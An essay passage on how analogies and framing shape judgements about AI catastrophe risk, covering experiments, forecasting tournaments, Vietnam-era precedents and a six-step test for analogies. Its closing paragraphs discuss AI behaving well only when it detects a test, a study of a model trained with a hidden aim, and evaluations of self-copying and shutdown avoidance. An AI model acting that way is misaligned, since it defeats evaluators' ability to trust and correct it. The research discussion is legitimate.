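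Writers on AI policy often assume a much larger effect. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) classifies metaphors used in political debate into 49 types and calls metaphors "highly persuasive", citing experiments including Thibodeau and Boroditsky's. In a review, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) also call framing powerful, but add that its effects are "not inevitable", because people can always describe the issue to themselves in another way.

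### Reminders of Munich and Vietnam

A historical comparison gives people more to reason about than a word like "beast", but they don't always use the relevant part. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science students to advise on an invented international crisis, in which an aggressive neighbour threatened a small country. Some read a description with incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, while others read one that recalled Vietnam, with refugees in small boats. These details had no bearing on what to do, yet students who read the Second World War version recommended more intervention. Their generation had learned from the Munich agreement of 1938 that giving in to an aggressor leads to a bigger war.

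Gilovich found the same kind of mistake among people with more experience. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players, and they gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. The samples were small, but Gilovich made the similarities irrelevant on purpose, so any influence they had was an error, which is not clear in most studies of persuasion.

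Leaders can also win support by making historical comparisons openly. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments in which 4,444 Americans read about a president's response to a foreign crisis. When the president justified the response with a historical analogy, the share of people who thought he had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher than when he gave no analogy. Analogies raised support more than appeals to gut feeling did, but no more than other rational justifications, such as experts' advice. The public seems to have treated the analogy as one reason among others, though most readers were in no position to check whether the history made it a good one.

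### Writing the analogies down

Forecasters can also use analogies in a more disciplined way. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tested a procedure they called structured analogies in 2007. It works like this:

1. An expert reads a description of a situation and a list of possible outcomes.
2. The expert writes down as many similar past cases as possible and rates how similar each one is.
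3. For each past case, the expert notes which of the listed outcomes it most resembles.
4. Somebody else turns these notes into a forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the most similar case.

The last step prevents experts from choosing an analogy to fit a forecast they have already decided on. Green and Armstrong tried the method on eight real conflicts, disguised so that the experts wouldn't recognise them. The conflicts included a protest by artists who had occupied a museum and a dispute between countries over river water.

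| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Choosing an outcome at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Unaided experts did hardly better than chance, so the improvement to 46% is substantial, even though most answers were still wrong. The 60% is harder to interpret, because experts who could think of several cases and had been personally involved in one may have known more about conflicts and might have done better with any method.

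Green and Armstrong's experts could draw on thousands of strikes, takeovers and border disputes whose outcomes they knew. Experts forecasting AI catastrophe would have to rate how closely a superintelligence resembles a conquistador, a dog or a steam boiler, and nobody has direct experience of the closest case. Two experts who followed the procedure faithfully would probably reach opposite forecasts, but if they wrote down their ratings, they would at least see which comparison they disagreed about.

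### Headlines and polls about AI

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments, with 10,800 people, that tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, but it doesn't show how years of such headlines affect the limited attention of journalists and legislators.

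A vivid headline can also make people more concerned about a danger without making them think it more likely. There is little evidence on whether metaphors change people's estimates of AI risk. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, describes dozens of studies that collect and classify metaphors for AI, but notes a lack of academic work on those used in debates about AI safety, such as "guardrails".

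The largest study that Making Science Public describes, by Cheng and colleagues, collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year. People whose metaphors portrayed AI as warm and competent were more likely to trust and use it. Making Science Public takes this as evidence that metaphors could be used to manipulate trust. But participants chose their own metaphors, so some may have called AI a friend because they already trusted it. To find out whether metaphors cause trust, researchers would have to assign them at random, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky did with metaphors for crime.

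AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* comes closer to testing which arguments change people's minds. Its arguments include the comparison with a second species, the danger of systems nobody understands and the opinions of experts. Each comes with a few counterarguments, and readers could vote on how convincing they found the argument. Only people who already followed the subject were likely to vote, and there was no comparison group who hadn't read the arguments, so the polls can't measure how much an argument changed anyone's mind.

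The question was also ambiguous. One AI Impacts reader complained that it didn't separate "existential risk is possible" from "is likely". The reader took it to mean "likely" and often voted no. Yet the argument from expert opinion on the same list cites estimates of 0.4% to 5%, which hardly anyone would call likely. A "no" could therefore come from someone who thinks the danger is imaginary or from someone who puts its probability at 30%, and those two people might want very different policies.

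One participant in a discussion of the same list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, on the forum LessWrong considered asking for a likelihood ratio for each argument instead, but decided against it because the arguments aren't independent. AI Impacts acknowledges that several of the ten describe the same route to catastrophe using different concepts. Another participant was worried about AI but thought none of the ten explained their worry very well.

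The wording of questions can also affect who answers a survey of experts. In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents said 5% or more. It also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who was one of about 20,000 researchers invited. He declined because he thought many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people worried about extinction. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey would overstate the typical researcher's estimate, though nobody knows by how much.

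The survey contains a partial check. According to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment more than a 10% chance, depending on the question. When asked instead how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans overall, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes. That category is broader, so we might have expected a higher percentage. Mentioning good outcomes alongside bad ones may have lowered the estimates a little, but more than a third of respondents took the danger seriously under either wording.

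The way a question is asked can greatly change the probabilities the general public gives. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people predict rare events, asked Americans how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5% among people who answered in percentages. Among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. The second group had read no argument about extinction, so most people evidently have no settled estimate for an analogy to change.

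### Forecasters who couldn't persuade each other

People who have thought about the question for years are much harder to persuade. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on particular risks. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events, usually over a year or two. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams for several months. They could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

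In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group. It chose 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it, and asked them to work out together why they disagreed. It published the results in 2024. The figures below are medians from the end of each project, in 2022 and 2023, before most of the evidence from current AI systems existed.

| Project | Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters or sceptics | AI experts or concerned group |
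|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Collaboration, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a collapse without recovery | 0.12% | 20% |

The institute picked the second project's participants for their disagreement, so the wider gap between them doesn't show that opinions had moved apart. Their forecasts changed little after weeks of reading each other's best arguments. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. If an analogy could settle the matter for well-informed people, someone would probably have used it.

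Both groups thought it likely that AI would surpass humans at most economically useful work before 2100, so they largely agreed on the first step in the case for catastrophe. But they reasoned from different starting points. Sceptics tended to begin with base rates. They argued that human extinction has never happened, that the world usually changes slowly, and that a claim that this time will be different needs strong evidence. The concerned group tended to begin with the arrival of something more capable than humans, and saw no reason to expect people to stay in charge. These starting points are two of the reference classes that give such different answers under Laplace's rule.

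Base rates explain part of the split, but the project didn't measure how much. The time frame also mattered. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes like a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Many sceptics evidently doubted that things would go so badly so soon more than they doubted that AI could do great harm.

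The groups also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between them. That makes it less surprising that analogies also left most of their disagreement in place.

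By 2025, the institute could check some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. Three were about scores on standard tests of AI models, and one was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached its gold medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned in 2022 to what actually happened.

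| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so more. They tend to expect slow change, which serves them well in politics but failed here. The four results are not independent, since the same improvements in AI models lay behind them all. The two groups were also about equally accurate across the tournament's other subjects. Still, the results give anyone who trusted the superforecasters' low estimates because of their record a reason to trust them less on how fast AI will advance.

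The institute found no clear relationship between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how high they put the long-term risk, so the short-term results don't show that the experts were also right about extinction. A forecaster who correctly predicted a mathematics score had shown some understanding of AI progress, but hadn't shown that they could judge whether AI systems would turn against people or whether anyone could stop them.

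The institute has since begun a longer, three-year project in which more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, answer new questions about AI every month. In its first results, from late 2025, the experts expected faster progress than the public did. Because many of the same people keep answering, researchers will be able to see whose estimates change after a new capability or a serious accident. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test for analogies by randomly assigning forecasters a comparison and recording their probability of catastrophe before and after.

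## What are the common misuses, and how can an analogy be tested?

For now, people have to judge each comparison by examining it. Some would rather do without comparisons. *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) collects ten comparisons, mostly from people worried about AI. Stuart Russell said that building superhuman AI is "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. The podcaster Rob Wiblin compared predicting future AI to predicting octopus behavior at a time when only the octopus's sea-snail ancestors existed.

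Barnett complains that such comparisons make people feel they have a model of how AI will work when nobody has one. He accepts analogies used to explain an idea or to show how someone pictures it. But he thinks an analogy is weak evidence unless it belongs to a reference class, in which case whoever offers it has to look for all the relevant cases, including those that count against it. Otherwise, he wants detailed arguments about AI itself.

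### Can anyone argue without analogies?

Barnett also described the future he expects, in which AIs are "born directly into our society", share many of our concepts because they learn from our data, and work alongside us everywhere. He called this a straightforward extrapolation of trends. In the discussion under the essay, David Manheim replied that Barnett had given no explicit model for this forecast and so was relying on informal reasoning, which is rooted in metaphor. Manheim called it "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". Another critic pointed out that the word "born" makes readers think of children, who rarely grow up to kill everyone. Barnett answered that he had meant the description as a picture, not an argument.

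Every forecast compares the future with something, if only the recent past. But someone who extrapolates a trend can name a number and a date, so other people can check whether the forecast came true. Nobody can set a date for checking whether AI has turned out to be like an octopus. Barnett's extrapolation is limited, though, because it covers AIs that match people or slightly exceed them, while the dispute is mostly about AIs far beyond that, where the trend has no data.

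Another participant proposed ranking models of how a thing works above reference classes, and reference classes above analogies. On this view, a reference class is just an analogy that hardly anyone disputes. The participant thought people could still answer one analogy with another, but should soon move on to discussing how closely each resembles AI.

The ranking is a sensible default, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Before 2007 few people in American finance worried about a nationwide fall in house prices, because there hadn't been a large one since the 1930s. A bad model can also do worse than a good analogy. Schaumann correctly guessed from the tails of his mice that his new compound would dull pain, although he had no model of how it worked.

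### The lion cub and Google Maps

Barnett's main examples come from a conversation between Wiblin and Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher then at Open Philanthropy. Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming for years, she said, but "it could just tear off your face when it's an adult". Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows that misaligned AI is possible, but suspects that people choose it over the dog because of the mood it creates.

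One reader replied that the retriever is the more selective choice, because people have domesticated so few species. That is a fair point about animals, since the geographer Jared Diamond found that people had domesticated 14 of 148 candidate species of large, plant-eating wild mammals. But an AI developer doesn't begin with a wild animal, so neither this count nor the retriever gives a success rate for AI.

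Wiblin and Cotra also discussed people who aren't worried about AI. Wiblin suggested that these people think of AI as a tool, and Cotra gave Google Maps as an example. She objected to the comparison because programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to make it do that, but nobody writes an AI's behaviour this way. Her objection is good, but Barnett complains that the chimpanzee analogy should have been tested in the same way. If it matters how Google Maps was made, it also matters that nobody shaped a chimpanzee's brain to make it helpful.

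Chris Leong, another commenter, defended the conversation, saying that people guard against bias by discussing several pictures. That helps only if the rival picture is strong. Barnett notes that Holden Karnofsky, a prominent grant-maker, used Google Maps as an example in 2012, but says the leading optimists of 2024 reasoned quite differently.

Some sceptics apply double standards too. Astral Codex Ten describes people who won't consider a catastrophe without a precise mathematical model of when and why it would happen. The same people worry that AI will entrench bias or erode trust, though they have no such model for either.

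### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Governments have made this mistake when deciding whether to fight a war. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Khong used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to study how the United States came to fight in Vietnam. Three precedents dominated the discussion. Munich was a warning against appeasement. In Korea, American troops had saved the South from a communist invasion, but China joined the war when they advanced into the North. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese communists had defeated the French.

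Khong argues that officials used these precedents to think through their decisions, not only to justify them afterwards. The precedents helped them judge what kind of war they faced, what was at stake and whether force would work. Munich could explain why they wanted to resist, but Korea better explains why they sent troops to defend South Vietnam without invading the North.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, had worked with the French during their war in Vietnam and expected the United States to fail there too. In October 1964 he listed ways in which Vietnam differed from Korea. South Korea, for example, had a stable government and was defended with United Nations authorisation. It had also faced an army crossing its border, while South Vietnam faced an insurgency. Later that month William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, wrote a 42-page paper on the options. According to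 the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, part of the State Department's published record, the paper did not try to answer all of Ball's arguments.

Officials examined the unwelcome precedent much more carefully. On 30 June 1965 William's brother McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a memo called *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965*. He pointed out that France had been trying to keep a colony, while the United States was there because South Vietnam had asked for help. He also noted that France had been bitterly divided at home, while 62% of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis. He concluded the two situations were "not fundamentally analogous".

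Many of these differences were real, but Bundy was comparing France after seven years of fighting with the United States near the start of its own ground war. To forecast the result, he needed to ask how united Americans would be seven years later. His troop figures have a similar problem. He counted 470,000 men on the French side against 350,000 (1.3 to 1), and 320,000 on the American side against at most 194,000 (1.6 to 1). The second count left out North Vietnam's regular army of more than 300,000, which he mentioned separately as being "in the background". If that army joined in, the American side would be outnumbered.

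Three weeks later Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, told a White House meeting that a diplomatic move would "harden the enemy", according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*. The same day he compared hesitation over Vietnam to the indolence of the democracies at Munich. But Ho Chi Minh led a poor farming country, and he differed from Hitler at least as much as Johnson's position differed from the French position.

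The last American combat troops left Vietnam in 1973, and South Vietnam fell two years later. That outcome doesn't prove that Dien Bien Phu was the best precedent to use in 1965, because a poor comparison can happen to give the right answer. The officials' mistake was to look hardest for differences between their own situation and the precedent whose lesson they disliked.

### Pens, bombs and coffee

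Geoffrey Hinton said that an AI takeover would be like nuclear war, because "we all lose". Yann LeCun instead compared AI to the ballpoint pen, joking about an engineer who invents it and faces calls for a ban because people could write misinformation with it.

Anyone could extend this exchange with comparisons to printing presses, viruses or calculators. Forum users call this "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one class with another and there is no agreed rule for choosing between them. Hinton and LeCun were also addressing different questions. Hinton argued that all countries have an interest in preventing a takeover, while LeCun argued that people shouldn't blame a tool for what its users do. Neither comparison gives a probability. To get one, somebody would have to choose a rule, such as "every technology whose inventors warned that it could kill millions", before looking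 at the outcomes, and then list every case that fits. Other people could still defend other rules, so the reference class problem would remain, but nobody could switch classes after seeing an inconvenient result.

A cruder mistake is to cite one failed prediction as though all such predictions fail. One social media thread argued that people used to fear coffee, that coffee turned out to be harmless, and that AI will therefore be harmless too. The coffee story shows only that some warnings are wrong. It isn't a clear example of a false alarm either, because kings feared coffee houses as places where people might plot revolution, and French revolutionaries did meet in them. Worried people make the same mistake if they use the story of Rutherford's "moonshine" as evidence that superintelligence is near. The story is only a reason not to call superintelligence impossible.

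Another mistake is to treat "it has never happened" as "it cannot happen". Wiblin, summarising the view of people who aren't worried, said that our tools have never "spun out of control" before. Hinton has often made the opposite point, that he knows of hardly any case, apart from a baby and its mother, in which something less intelligent controls something more intelligent. It would be just as wrong to conclude from Hinton's observation that people can't control a superintelligence. A missing precedent is informative only if the event has had many chances to occur, and people have not yet had a chance to try controlling a machine that far exceeds them at almost everything.

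### The actress and the cigarette

An analogy that makes one point well can mislead people who take more from it. Yudkowsky has described a chatbot's personality as a character played by "an unseen actress". This explains well that a model which talks like a kind assistant could also talk like a villain. But an actress also has wishes of her own outside the role, and the analogy can't settle whether an AI has anything like them, since that is part of the dispute.

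Supporters of openly publishing powerful AI models sometimes stretch a comparison with computer security. Revealing a software flaw usually helps defenders, who can then repair it, and some people conclude that publishing the models will also favour defenders. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, replies that the weaknesses such models exploit may lie in society, where a repair can be slow, expensive or impossible. For example, nobody can remove people's willingness to believe a convincing lie as quickly as a company can patch a web browser.

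People can also attack an analogy as though it were the whole argument. In an example from *Analogy bank for AI safety*, someone argues that governments should regulate AI because, like cigarettes, it might do more harm than good. An opponent could reply that smokers cost taxpayers less overall because they die younger, and the two might then spend an hour on health spending without discussing AI. Likewise, Collier was right about how alchemists worked, but the danger of superintelligence doesn't depend on alchemists. Gillen thought MacAskill made a similar mistake about evolution by treating the book's first step as its full argument.

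People worried about AI catastrophe also misuse analogies when they choose a weak one to refute. The analogy bank quotes Russell's imitation of a sceptic who says that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. This argument is easy to refute because a calculator has no goals and can't act, but refuting it doesn't answer Kapoor and Narayanan.

One participant in the debate over Barnett's essay thinks people should judge only the point an analogy is used to make, not the analogy's source. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaken strings, and students don't object that fields and strings differ in other ways. This is good advice as long as the speaker has a definite point. If somebody says only that AI is like an alien, listeners have to guess the point, and many will think of alien invaders from films.

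### Fifty-five things that AI might be like

In law and policy, the choice of analogy can affect decisions even when no one offers it as an argument. Maas catalogued 55 comparisons, including AI as a brain, a slave, a weapon, a mirror and the new electricity, and noted what each encourages policymakers to think about. Policymakers who see AI as a field of science will tend to protect openness, while those who see it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons will think about races between states.

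He shows the effect with older examples. The American military called the internet "cyberspace" and treated it as another place to fight, like land, sea, air and space. This helped expand the military's role in computer security and supported creating a new command. Courts also have to choose between analogies for AI. American law protects websites from liability for what their users post. If judges compare a chatbot to a search engine, its maker may share some of that protection, but if they compare it to an author, the maker may be liable for what it writes.

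A comparison can also hide a problem. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* explains Maas's worry about calling AI a "product". Product safety law already exists, so the word makes regulation look straightforward. But regulators who think only about harm to consumers may miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system, such as a laboratory accident.

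Maas says that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That is a reasonable standard for a regulator deciding which problems to examine, but not for estimating probability, because whether people will be able to switch off a superintelligence doesn't depend on the metaphor. A starting metaphor can also keep people from asking relevant questions. Someone who first calls AI a tool may never ask whether it could have goals of its own, and someone who first calls it an alien may never ask whether training could make its goals familiar. Maas recommends asking what other comparisons were available and which features the chosen one hides.

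### A test in six steps

The following test combines his questions with Bartha's conditions and the arithmetic of likelihood ratios.

1. **State the claim.** "AI is like a chimpanzee" is not yet a claim. Write down what should follow about AI, and whether it is supposed to be possible or likely.
2. **Name the mechanism.** Explain what caused the outcome in the source and why the same cause would operate in AI.
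3. **List the differences.** For each, note whether it makes the conclusion about AI more or less likely. A list whose entries all point the same way is probably incomplete.
4. **Try the opposite analogy.** Find the best comparison for the opposite conclusion, and examine it just as strictly.
5. **Say how far the estimate should move.** Ask how much more easily people could have found such a comparison if the claim were true than if it were false.
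6. **Look for direct evidence.** Work out what researchers would see in AI systems if the mechanism were there, and check whether they have seen it.

Bundy carried out the third step for Dien Bien Phu, but he also needed to do it for Korea and Munich. People who complete the second step can sometimes drop the comparison. *Analogy bank for AI safety* notes that once someone has worked out exactly why the source led to its outcome, they may be able to make the same argument about AI directly.

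### A raised chimpanzee and a bred dog

Cotra's chimpanzee and Barnett's retriever make a good trial of the test, because they lead to opposite conclusions.

People use the stronger form of the chimpanzee analogy to argue that an AI that behaves well while it is weak will probably turn on people once it is powerful. Others use the dog analogy to argue that an AI trained to be friendly will probably stay friendly. Both conclusions are about what is likely, so an example showing that the outcome is possible is not enough to establish either.

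In 2009 a 14-year-old chimpanzee called Travis, whom a Connecticut couple had raised from infancy, attacked his owner's friend Charla Nash. She lost her hands and much of her face. His kind upbringing had not made Travis a safe adult, because it acted on a brain that evolution had shaped for life among chimpanzees.

Dogs also grow up with people, but people chose which of their ancestors bred. The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev tested how much such selection matters in an experiment on foxes that began in 1959. He bred from the tamest animals in each generation and gave the foxes little contact with people, so that any tameness would come from breeding rather than training. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were in the tamest category, eager for human company, and by the twentieth, 35% were. His team also bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes became more aggressive.

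So the chimpanzee shows what upbringing can fail to change, and the foxes show what selection can change. AI training is closer to selection, because it alters the model's dispositions themselves. This favours the dog, but the other differences don't all do so:

| Difference | Which way it points |
|---|---|
| Nobody shaped the chimpanzee's dispositions, but developers shape an AI's | AI is safer than the chimpanzee suggests |
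| An AI doesn't inherit a chimpanzee's drives, though it does learn from human writing, which is full of deceit and violence | AI is somewhat safer than the chimpanzee suggests |
| Developers can adjust a model in much finer detail than breeders can adjust an animal | AI is safer than the dog suggests |
| A fox doesn't know that somebody is scoring its behaviour, but an AI may | AI is more dangerous than the dog suggests |
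| Breeders could always overpower a dog that turned out badly | AI is more dangerous than the dog suggests |
| Neither animal could outwit a government | AI is more dangerous than either suggests |

The fourth step is already done, since each animal is the other's opposite. The next step is to estimate how much the analogies should change a probability. Suppose someone starts with a 30% estimate that a powerful AI will turn on people. Worried people could have found the chimpanzee analogy even if AI were safe, so a likelihood ratio of 1.1 is generous, and it would raise the estimate to 32%. Giving the dog analogy equal weight in the opposite direction would bring it back to 30%. Someone who thinks training resembles breeding more than upbringing might give the chimpanzee a ratio of 1.05 and the dog 0.8, which would lower the estimate from 30% to about 26%. These ratios are judgements, but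 it would be hard to defend any that moved the estimate to 5% or 90%.

The table also suggests where to look for direct evidence. The dog analogy is reassuring only if good behaviour in training reflects what an AI is really like, and an AI that recognises a test could behave well just to pass it. Researchers can therefore compare how models act when they seem to think a situation is real and when they seem to think it is a test. They can also check whether people can detect a hidden aim. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have one and asked four teams to find it. Three teams did so using the model's weights and training data, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. The model was far weaker than a superintelligence and the researchers had planted the aim themselves, so the result justifies only a modest change in anyone's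 estimate of the probability of catastrophe.
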